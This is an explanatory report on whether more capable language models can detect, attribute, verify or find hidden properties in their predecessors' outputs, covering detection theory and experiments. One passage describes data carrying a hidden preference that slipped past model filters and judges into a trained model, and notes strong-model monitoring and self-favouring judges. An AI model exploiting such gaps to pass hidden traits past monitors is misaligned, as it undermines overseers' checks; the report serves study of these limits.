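# Can a more capable AI model reliably recognize the outputs of its weaker predecessors?

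## The assumption and the meanings of "recognize"

Developers often replace their large language models, usually with more capable ones. People have therefore begun to use the newest model to grade the writing of its predecessors, search it for mistakes, or keep it out of the next model's training data. They rarely state the assumption behind this, that a stronger model can recognize a weaker model's writing. A predecessor here means an earlier, less capable model, normally from the same developer.

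People use "recognize" to mean identifying who wrote an output, finding its errors, or detecting a bias it would pass on to other models. Suppose a new model receives an essay, a mathematical proof and a training set of ten thousand short questions with answers, all from a model two generations older. It might notice that a machine wrote the essay, and perhaps which machine. Authorship hardly matters in the proof, where a mathematician would want the new model to notice that the fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero. In the training data, the new model might flag the answers as machine-written and catch a few false ones, but still miss a bias in the older model that will reappear in any model trained on them. Success with the essay is weak evidence that the new model would succeed with the proof or the training data.

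### How a language model writes and reads

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model might follow "The study found that" with "participants" 8% of the time, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same request can yield a different essay each time. A setting called temperature can sharpen the probabilities before the draw, which makes the text more predictable, or flatten them, which makes it more varied and less coherent.

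Reading can use the same numbers. Instead of drawing a token, the program looks up the probability of the token that is already there, and multiplies these along the text:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(last token, given all before it)

This product is the likelihood of the text. If a model gives "participants" 8% and then gives "who" 10%, the two-token continuation has a likelihood of 0.8%. *DiffSampling* (2025), a paper on ways of drawing tokens, notes that training a model to predict text lets it both score existing text and generate new text. Since the likelihood of a whole page is tiny, researchers often report perplexity, a measure of the average surprise per token. A text in which every token had a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses perplexity as a baseline for recognition, on the expectation that a model will assign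 lower perplexity to its own news summaries than to human ones.

Most people who want to know where a text came from, though, paste it into a chat and ask instead of looking at these numbers. The model generates its answer token by token, like any other answer, and that answer may not agree with the likelihood the model would assign to the text. So an experiment that asks a model about a text and one that uses the same model's likelihoods can measure rather different things.

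Training has two stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several responses and the model learns to make the preferred kind more probable. Barolo stresses that both steps change the next-token probabilities.

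The two stages affect recognition differently. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that is mostly human, while post-training moves it away from that mixture toward the way an assistant talks. Pretraining data also has a cutoff date. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it is 30 September 2024. A new model's pretraining data may include a great deal of its predecessor's writing or almost none, depending on when that writing reached the web. This exposure, the amount of a source's writing (or of writing about it) in a model's training data, is separate from the model's capability.

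### What "more capable" measures

Developers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, each covering a narrow range of abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a way to combine many benchmarks so that models evaluated on different ones can be scored on a single scale. Epoch's Capabilities Index applies this method. The difference between two models' scores on such a scale reasonably approximates the capability gap between a reader and a writer.

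The overall index remains a stand-in for capability. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on it by 166 to 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Such reversals are presumably rarer between models two generations apart. Test scores can also diverge from useful work, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A high index score is at best indirect evidence about how well a model reads somebody else's text.

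### Five tasks under one word

The simplest task is detection. A detector, which may be a language model or a purpose-built program, classifies a text as written by a person or a machine, without identifying which machine.

Attribution means naming the model that wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, scored answers at three levels: the laboratory (Anthropic), the model family (Claude Opus) and the exact model (Claude Opus 5.5). Recognizing a predecessor often requires naming the exact model, because a model and its replacement share a laboratory and frequently a family name.

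Self-recognition means telling one's own text from everyone else's. A person may do this by remembering having written it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for language models, assumes no such memory and defines the task as authorship attribution from statistical regularities in the text. Published results conflict. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports very high accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on passages of a sentence or two, whereas the models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) mostly failed. Neither result is about predecessors, but both are relevant because a new model might mistake an old one's text for its own.

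Finding errors doesn't involve identifying the author. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a generator produces a solution and a verifier judges it. The verifier sees the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, writes out its reasoning and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The new model has to do the same with the proof.

The last task is to detect hidden properties, meaning facts about a text, or about the model that produced it, that the wording doesn't reveal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) provides a clear example. The researchers gave the small model GPT-4.1 nano a standing instruction to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, a filter removed telltale words, and a third model flagged only about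 2% of the remaining paraphrases. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. It named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

Only two of the five animals in that experiment showed a strong effect, and the same model wrote the data and learned from it. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. It is unsettled how widely the effect occurs, but one example is enough to show that a batch of data can pass two model judges and still carry something they missed.

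A reader can do very well at one of the five tasks and fail at a related one. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the prose of 96.5% of the fully AI-written texts as machine-written. They also had 34 models write new stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked Fable 5.2 to name the model behind each. It gave the exact name for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and for 64% of the texts by three models that had been public since before mid-2025. So for the essay in the opening example, the older model's age may help recognition more than its weakness does.

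### The assumption as an argument

Written out with its premises, the assumption looks like this:

1. The weaker model's outputs differ from the alternatives, whether those are human texts, other models' texts or correct answers.
2. Greater capability makes the difference visible.
3. The reader knows which source the difference points to.
4. Noticing differences includes noticing mistakes.
5. Everything that matters in an output leaves a visible trace.

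Therefore a more capable model can reliably recognize the outputs of its weaker predecessors.

Someone can reject one premise and still keep part of the conclusion, since detection needs only the first two. Premise 1 looks safe for old models but less safe as models improve, because a model that had learned human text perfectly would leave no traces to detect. Premise 2 makes a small leap, because proving theorems and noticing how another writer uses dashes are different skills, and the usual benchmarks mostly test skills like the first.

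Premise 3 concerns knowledge. A reader may notice that a text has a distinct manner but not know which model it belongs to, or attribute it to the wrong one. Desai and colleagues found that their three strongest readers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its model on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. If those reports are right, the readers noticed a real resemblance but drew a false conclusion from it.

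The meaning of "difference" shifts in premise 4. A proof that looks like an old model's work in every line may be valid, and one that reads like a textbook may contain a false step. Zhou and colleagues provide some support for the premise. They found that weak generators' errors are easier to detect than strong generators' errors, because weak generators more often contradict themselves on the surface. This is encouraging for predecessors in particular, but it doesn't show that a verifier will find errors that aren't on the surface.

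The dolphin experiment bears directly on premise 5, by far the strongest of the five claims. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same source, compared how the copies' parameters had changed, and recovered the hidden preference from what the changes had in common. This method doesn't rely on premise 5, because it never has to find the preference in the wording of the data. A defender of the premise could reply that a preference for dolphins doesn't matter, and that a property serious enough to matter would show up somewhere in the text. The experiment can't settle that, since it tested only preferences for animals.

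Different practices depend on different parts of the assumption. A teacher who screens essays for machine writing relies on premises 1 and 2, as does a developer who removes machine-written pages from a training set. Removing one particular predecessor's text, or checking whether a rival has distilled a company's model, also requires premise 3. Choosing the strongest available model as a verifier depends on premises 2 and 4 but not 3, because verifying a solution doesn't require knowing who wrote it. Zhou and colleagues remark that this practice "rests on the assumption" that the better a model can solve a problem, the better it can judge solutions to it. Premise 5 matters most when people conclude that there is nothing to find because a strong model found nothing, as they do when they train on filtered data from an older model or use a strong model to monitor a weaker one.

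Premise 3 is also the one people may hope is false, because a model that judges text may rate it too highly if it recognizes the text as its own or as the work of another model in its family.

### Measuring "reliably"

A judge's reliability depends on which mistakes one counts. The table gives invented counts for two judges, a detector and a verifier. The detector gives higher scores to texts that seem more machine-like. The verifier only accepts or rejects an answer, so "high" means accepted and "low" means rejected.

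| What the judge read | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: 100 human texts | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Detector: 100 machine texts | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Verifier: 100 correct answers | 5 | – | 95 |
| Verifier: 100 wrong answers | 40 | – | 60 |

If only high scores count as machine-written, the detector catches 70 of the 100 machine texts and wrongly flags 2 of the 100 human texts, a false-positive rate of 2%. If middle scores count too, it catches 90 machine texts, but the false-positive rate rises to 20%. Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that detector users should first set the false-positive rate they can tolerate, for example 0.5%, and then compare how much machine text each detector catches.

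AUC summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, a machine text with a high score scores above 98 human texts and ties with 2, so its chance is 0.99. The chance is 0.89 for a middle score and 0.40 for a low one. Weighting these by the share of machine texts in each column gives an AUC of 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.40, or about 0.91. Even with this AUC, the detector wrongly flags one human text in five when the cut-off is set to catch nine machine texts in ten.

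The verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. On a batch of 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, its verdicts are right about 90% of the time, but it accepts six of the ten wrong answers it was meant to catch. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the two rates, which gives 67.5% here; a verifier that accepted everything would get 50%. Tests of authorship have the same problem. If ten models each write a tenth of the texts, a model that always denies being the author is right 90% of the time without recognizing anything. *Know Thyself?* sets its baseline at 90%, and most of the models it tested scored below that.

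## When two sources of text can be told apart

Premise 1 is that a weaker model's outputs differ from human texts, or from any other texts a reader might confuse them with. Statisticians can measure the size of this difference and work out how well the best possible reader could tell the sources apart. They treat each source as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. A language model's probability for a text is called its likelihood. Human writing has no such explicit distribution, but it is useful to assume one.

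### How much two sources overlap

In a hypothetical case, an older model uses a certain turn of phrase in 10% of its sentences, and human writers use it in 5% of theirs. The two write identically in every other respect, and each sentence is independent of the rest. A reader gets one sentence and has to decide whether the model or a human wrote it.

Total variation distance, or TV, adds up the differences between the probabilities that two sources P and Q give to each text, then halves the sum:

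TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Only two kinds of sentence matter here, those with the phrase and those without. The sources' probabilities of producing each kind differ by 0.05, so TV is 0.05. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that if the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest average error any reader can achieve is ½(1 − TV). For one sentence, that is 47.5%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even a more capable reader can't improve on this, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Perfect detection would require a TV of 1, which is impossible when a language model samples from its full vocabulary, because the model gives every human text a nonzero probability.

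### The best possible test

The likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of a text under one source by its probability under the other. A sentence with the phrase has a ratio of 0.10/0.05, or 2, which is evidence for the model. A sentence without it has a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is slight evidence for a person. The tester picks a cut-off and classifies any text with a higher ratio as machine-written.

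A test sorts every possible text into a "machine" pile or a "human" pile. A text in the machine pile adds its human probability to the false-positive rate, and a text in the human pile adds its machine probability to the share of machine texts that the test misses. The sum of these two error rates is smallest when each text goes where it adds less. A cut-off of 1 does exactly this, so no other test has a smaller sum. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove this for any pair of sources, and the smallest sum is 1 − TV.

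A tester who can tolerate only a few false positives raises the cut-off. Flagging the texts with the highest ratios still catches the most machine writing for a given rate of false positives. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933.

### A ceiling on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on any detector's AUC:

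AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. Averaging this maximum over all false-positive rates gives the formula. The limit is 0.595 at a TV of 0.1 and 0.875 at a TV of 0.5. A teacher who wants to catch 90% of machine-written essays with 1% false positives needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the ideal test, the likelihood-ratio test, may fall short of the limit. In the phrase example, the limit is an AUC of 0.549, but the test reaches only 0.525. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human source, one can construct a machine source for which the ideal test meets the limit exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues write as if the test met it for every pair of sources, which the phrase example contradicts. The ideal test's AUC is, however, at least ½ + TV/2 for every pair.

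| TV | Lowest possible average error | AUC of the ideal test lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.525 and 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.55 and 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.95 and 0.995 |

### What more text adds

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection would get harder as models came to imitate people more closely. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a small TV for one sample needn't stay small for many. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If one sample has a TV of δ, then n independent samples have a TV of at least

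1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2)

The proof uses a counting test. The test takes the set of texts that the model produces more often than people do, counts how many of the n samples fall in it, and flags the account if the count is closer to what the model would produce. With δ = 0.1, a thousand samples guarantee a TV above 0.98. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it. In the paper's experiments, on text from models of 2023 and earlier, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer.

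The two results are compatible. Two sources become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike, but if they don't change, a reader can tell them apart more easily with more text. This helps with recognizing predecessors, because an old model that its developer has stopped changing can't become more like human writing, and readers can keep collecting its output.

Schnell points out, however, that the error need not approach zero as texts get longer without further assumptions about how the sources differ. Suppose a model wrote half of its essays exactly as a person would and the other half in its own style. TV could then never exceed 0.5, however long the essays, and even the best reader would be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

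Mixing within a text makes the sources less difficult to tell apart than other mixing does. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the sample-size bound to machine text that is partly human-like. If half of the text is human-like, the same guarantee requires four times as much text. Chakraborty and colleagues find that the required number rises further when sentences depend on one another, as they do in a real essay.

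### What knowing more habits adds

Likelihood ratios multiply across independent sentences, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In the phrase example, a sentence with the phrase adds 0.693 nats in favour of the model and a sentence without it subtracts 0.054. If the model is in fact the writer, the average per sentence is

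0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.021 nats

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sources. A reader who starts from even odds and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence, which takes about 223 sentences. If a person wrote the text, the evidence builds up a little more slowly, at 0.017 nats a sentence, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a person takes about 276 sentences.

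These are averages, and the running total for any one text fluctuates around them. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, compares it to a random walk with drift. A text of 223 sentences by the model should contain about 22 uses of the phrase. A text with 18 uses, which is not unusual, gives odds of only 4 to 1, while one with 27 gives more than 3,000 to 1.

A reader who knows twenty independent habits of this kind gets twenty times the evidence from each sentence, about 0.41 nats, and reaches odds of 100 to 1 in about 11 sentences. That is a paragraph or two, while a reader who knows only one habit needs a chapter. This difference is the clearest case for premise 2, that capability makes differences visible. Capability can't reduce the overlap between the sources, but a more capable reader may use more of the available evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative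 autoregressive models*, model an imperfect judge in much this way, with an "attending fraction" for the share of the evidence that the judge picks up. A reader who knows one of the twenty habits has an attending fraction of 1/20 and so needs twenty times as much text.

Real habits tend to occur together. If the twenty habits formed ten inseparable pairs, they would provide only as much evidence as ten independent habits, and the reader would need 22 sentences. Schnell stresses that the starting odds matter too. If only one text in a hundred comes from the model, evidence of 100 to 1 leaves the reader at roughly even odds. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that the model wrote the text, the reader would need about 445 sentences when relying on one habit, or 22 when relying on twenty independent habits.

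### Why a weaker generator should be easier to separate from people

A model's average surprise per token on human text is the sum of the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between human writing and the model, which better training reduces. This divergence is often called the excess loss. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, connected it to detection. For a fixed false-positive rate, the share of machine texts that the ideal test misses shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, at a rate equal to the excess loss. Text from a model that predicts human writing poorly can therefore be detected from fewer tokens.

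Liu's rule of thumb is that the number of tokens needed equals the logarithm of the desired odds divided by the excess loss. For a weak model with an excess loss of 0.2 nats per token, the odds would reach 100 to 1 after about 23 tokens. For a stronger one at 0.05 nats, this would take about 92. TV shrinks along with the excess loss because it can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses this inequality to cap a detector's advantage over guessing.

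Few direct measurements exist. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the total variation distance (TV) between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model family, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which discards nearly all information about style.

Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a stronger result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They showed that any program that can distinguish a model's output from its training text can be used to improve the model's predictions. So if training has already pushed the loss about as low as it will go, no program of limited size can tell the two apart. Their proof covers recurrent neural networks and programs that examine a limited number of tokens at a time.

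For a reader that looks at 10 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof uses a generator on the order of a million times larger than the reader. When a stronger model reads a weaker predecessor's text, the size difference is reversed, so the theorem doesn't rule out recognition. The stronger model may still fail for other reasons.

All of this applies most clearly to base models. After post-training, a newer assistant could write better than its predecessor while sounding less like a person. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the general point with Go, where a program can play superbly in a way that no one would mistake for human play. The idea that weaker assistants are easier to spot is therefore a guess that needs testing.

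### What an actual reader lacks

The ideal test divides the probability that one source would produce a text by the probability that the other would, so it needs a model of both sources. A capable new model may predict human text very well, but that only helps it estimate how likely a person would be to write the text. Whether it can also estimate this for the older model depends on its exposure to that model's writing.

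A developer who has kept the old model can run it to get the missing probability. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) built tests on this idea in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*. When the candidates are all known models, their test compares how improbable the text is under each one. When the tester has only one model and wants to know whether it wrote the text, the test compares how improbable the text is under that model with the average expected for the model's own writing. The error rates of both tests fall exponentially with the length of the text, provided that the alternative source differs from the model by some minimum amount. When the tester could only draw samples from the model, about 1,000 samples at each position worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most settings. These tests require access to the old model, but they don't require a more capable one.

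Human writing is also hard to characterize. As Schnell argues, it has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. In the phrase example, a person who used the telltale phrase in 10% of sentences would look exactly like the model, and a detector given more of that person's writing would become more confident in the wrong answer.

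Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, allow for this by testing the model against a whole class of human writers, while someone replaces a share of the model's tokens. They found an exact boundary for that share. Below it, errors vanish as the text gets longer. At or above it, the edited text can match one of the human writers exactly, so no test works. In the phrase example, if each sentence counts as a token and the replacements fall at random, the boundary is one half. An editor who could see the finished text could defeat any test by changing only one sentence in twenty, which would remove half of the uses of the phrase. The ideal test also requires knowing the class of human writers and the share of replacements, which Li and colleagues acknowledge testers generally don't know.

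Estimates of how far real readers fall short of an ideal judge are mostly guesswork. Liu made a rough estimate from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60–70% of the time, which Liu converts to 0.01–0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge should have extracted about 0.14 nats per token from a model of GPT-4's size, so the players would have needed 5 to 14 times as much text as an ideal judge. This range is loose because the calculation relies on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute and the game used several models. A language model might also do much better or worse than the human players. For some pairs of sources, no feasible computation could carry out the ideal test, even though the test would easily tell them apart.

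## Detecting machine-written text with a larger or newer model

Detection is the easiest test of Premise 2, that greater capability makes a model's traces visible. Two experiments from before 2025 seem to contradict each other. In one, larger models were much better detectors than smaller ones and did best on small models' text, while the other had the opposite result on both counts.

### Larger detectors with labelled examples

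*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a language model that writes a news article from details such as a headline, an outlet and a date. Grover came in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers turned each size into a detector by adding a small layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of an article and outputs "human" or "machine". They trained each detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles, then tested it on 8,000 new ones. For every pairing of detector and generator, they used the sampling setting that made detection hardest.

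The table shows the share of articles that each detector classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | 1.5B generator | 355M generator | 124M generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover, 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| GPT-2, 124M | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| FastText, 11M | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

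Every detector did better as the generator got smaller, and larger Grover detectors beat smaller ones on all three generators. Grover detectors were right 90–92% of the time against generators of their own size, so the difference in size mattered more than the size of either model. The 1.5B detector misclassified about one article in 500 when the 124M model was the generator, while the 124M detector misclassified more than one in four when the 1.5B model was the generator.

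Premise 2 predicts this, but the detector's similarity to the generator mattered as well as its size. The 355M version of GPT-2 has the same architecture as the 355M Grover, yet it scored 77.2% where Grover scored 91.0%. Even the 124M Grover beat the 355M GPT-2 on all three generators. Grover was trained on news articles and GPT-2 on general web pages, so part of Grover's advantage may be familiarity with news. BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap and usually did better than one-directional models on classification tasks at the time, also trailed Grover at equal size, even after extra training on news. A new model reading text from its own developer's older model is probably closer to the Grover case than to the GPT-2 one.

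A Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles also recognized news written by the largest GPT-2 as machine-made with 96% accuracy, so the traces weren't unique to Grover.

Zellers and colleagues also investigated what made Grover's articles detectable. In training, Grover only continues text that people wrote. When it writes an article, it continues its own text, so one odd word makes the context slightly unlike anything in training, which makes another odd word more likely. The researchers call this exposure bias. When they let Grover sample freely, its articles had a higher perplexity than human articles under the same model, and the difference grew with length.

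The usual remedy is to draw only from the most probable tokens, for example those that together hold 96% of the probability. This leaves a different trace, because the text never contains the less probable words that people occasionally use. If human writing followed the model's probabilities, the chance of a person avoiding the remaining 4% for 100 tokens in a row would be 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7%, and for 200 tokens about 0.03%. Detection was hardest when the cut-off lay between 94% and 98%, where the drift and the missing tail are both fairly faint.

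A detector can identify the missing tail of improbable words only if it can estimate roughly where the generator's tail begins. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why Grover was the best detector of Grover's text, because models trained on the same data assign low probabilities to the same words.

### Larger detectors without examples

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, gave their detectors no labelled examples. They tried 23 models, from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, as detectors of text from 15 generators. For each generator they mixed 300 human passages with 300 machine-written ones, which the generator had produced by continuing the first 20 tokens of each human passage. The detector then had to separate the two groups using a single number, the curvature of the text:

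d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

Here p(x) is the likelihood of the text under the detector, and x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are k copies of it in which another language model replaced about 15% of the tokens with plausible alternatives. Curvature is therefore high when a text is much more probable than its altered copies. The test comes from DetectGPT, a 2023 detector, and classifies a text as machine-written if its curvature is high. It assumes that a model's output consists of words to which the model assigned high probability, so almost any change makes the text less probable. People choose words for other reasons, so changing a few of them should lower the probability less.

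This works when a model is used to detect its own text. OPT-6.7B, from a family of models that Meta released openly, had an AUC of 0.91 on its own text but did badly on other models' text. Its average AUC across the generators was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while OPT-125M, the smallest model in the family, averaged 0.92. On text from ChatGPT, OPT-125M scored 0.81 and OPT-6.7B scored 0.58.

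The amount of training had a similar effect. Pythia, another open model family, includes snapshots of each model from different points in its training. Among these snapshots, the finished model was consistently the worst detector, and one from the middle of training was the best. Getting better at predicting text, rather than size itself, seems to have made models worse at this test.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A small and a large detector each read a human passage and a passage by another small model.

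| Detector and passage | Log-likelihood | Average for altered copies | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, human passage | −300 | −310 | 10 |
| Small detector, machine passage | −220 | −250 | 30 |
| Large detector, human passage | −240 | −265 | 25 |
| Large detector, machine passage | −255 | −270 | 15 |

The small detector predicts human writing poorly, so it assigns similarly low probabilities to the human passage and its altered copies. The machine passage is full of the predictable wording that small models tend to produce, so the detector assigns it a very high probability, and altering the passage lowers that probability. A cut-off of 20 separates the passages correctly.

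The large detector models human writing much better. It assigns the human passage a fairly high probability, and a lower one to an altered copy that replaces a good word with a worse one. It also assigns low probabilities to some of the small model's word choices, which lowers the likelihood of the machine passage. The same cut-off now flags the human passage as machine-written, but not the machine one. In the experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that detectors generally gave higher curvature to machine text than to human text only when the generator was at least as large as the detector, which is the reverse of the situation with a weaker predecessor.

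A likelihood-ratio test compares a text's probability under the generator with its probability under human writing. The curvature rule uses only the generator's probability, which it estimates with the detector's likelihood. This is reasonable as long as the detector's output resembles the generator's more than it resembles human writing. As the detector gets better at predicting human writing, its likelihood becomes a better estimate of the text's probability under human writing instead.

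Reversing the rule, so that low curvature is a sign of machine writing, would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. But the tester would first have to know that the generator was weaker than the detector, since the original rule is right for stronger generators. If the texts came from a mix of older and newer models, either version of the rule would be backwards for some of them.

### What the examples supply

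The larger models in both experiments were better models of language, but only the Grover detectors had examples from which to learn how to use that advantage. Ten thousand labelled articles can teach a detector whether a generator's text is more or less probable than human text, where its sampling cuts off unlikely words, and any other difference between the two. Mireshghallah's detectors used a fixed rule that treated high likelihood as a sign of machine writing, which was wrong when a strong detector scored text from a weak generator.

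In the Grover experiment, accuracy also depended heavily on the examples the detector was trained on. When its only machine-written examples were 16 to 256 articles by the 1.5B generator, its accuracy stayed around 50%, so even a capable detector was guessing. When Zellers and colleagues added articles by the 355M generator to bring the total to 5,000, accuracy rose to about 78%. With 5,000 articles by the 1.5B generator, it reached about 92%. Examples from a related model therefore gave much of the benefit of examples from the right one.

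The examples explain the direction of the contradiction but may not explain all of it, because the two experiments also differed in their models, texts and sampling settings.

A detector trained on labelled examples from some models may work less well on text from others. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) tested simple classifiers trained on 284 measurable features, such as vocabulary richness and sentence structure. The data covered 30 language models in seven families. On macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to human and machine text, the classifiers averaged 0.74 when trained on the model family they were tested on and 0.62 when trained on all the other families. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.53 for models from the research group EleutherAI, but rose slightly for OpenAI's models,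 from 0.56 to 0.61. Vocabulary richness was the only group of features whose removal consistently hurt performance on unfamiliar families.

More powerful detectors have the same difficulty. In that study, a neural network called Longformer scored 0.91 on familiar kinds of text but 0.70 on new kinds of text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple classifier fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, so it did better than Longformer on the new text. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven popular detectors, some trained on labels and some based on likelihood, on subjects and models the detectors had not encountered before. The detectors performed poorly, and moderately careful prompting got a good deal of machine text past them.

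Commercial detectors have done better. Jabarian and Imas compared three of them and one open-source detector on text of many kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, rarely mistook human text for machine text or machine text for human, and its results varied little with which model had written the text. It largely kept its accuracy on passages of under 50 words and on text that another program had rewritten to sound more human. It was also the only one of the four that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% without missing much more machine text.

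Machine-written text is harder to detect when the model is deliberately imitating human writing. Epoch AI collected passages that known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022, and had language models imitate them. The detectors it tried in July 2026 rarely flagged the real passages but missed some of the imitations.

### Asking a model directly

All these methods require someone to build a detector. Asking a chat model who wrote a text is simpler, but research from 2024 and 2025 mostly found it unreliable. In May 2026, people accused a writer, since cleared of misconduct, of using AI to write a story in the literary magazine *Granta*. The magazine was widely mocked for investigating by asking Claude. Desai and colleagues, who recount the episode, think this approach was a few months premature rather than naive.

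By September, the testing company Vals AI had found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors on private writing samples. In November, Desai and colleagues extended this to 72 models released since July 2024. They gave each model the same prompt and one document, with no examples, tools or web access. The model had to judge separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas, list its evidence with quotations, and estimate AI's share of each. An estimate of at least one half counted as a verdict of "AI".

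The 860 test documents included all four combinations of human or AI prose with human or AI ideas, and each combination counted for a quarter of the score. A model that guessed at random or always gave the same answer would get both labels right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, scored 27%.

| Model | Released | Both labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 27% |
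| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 54% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | October 2026 | 35% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 91% |

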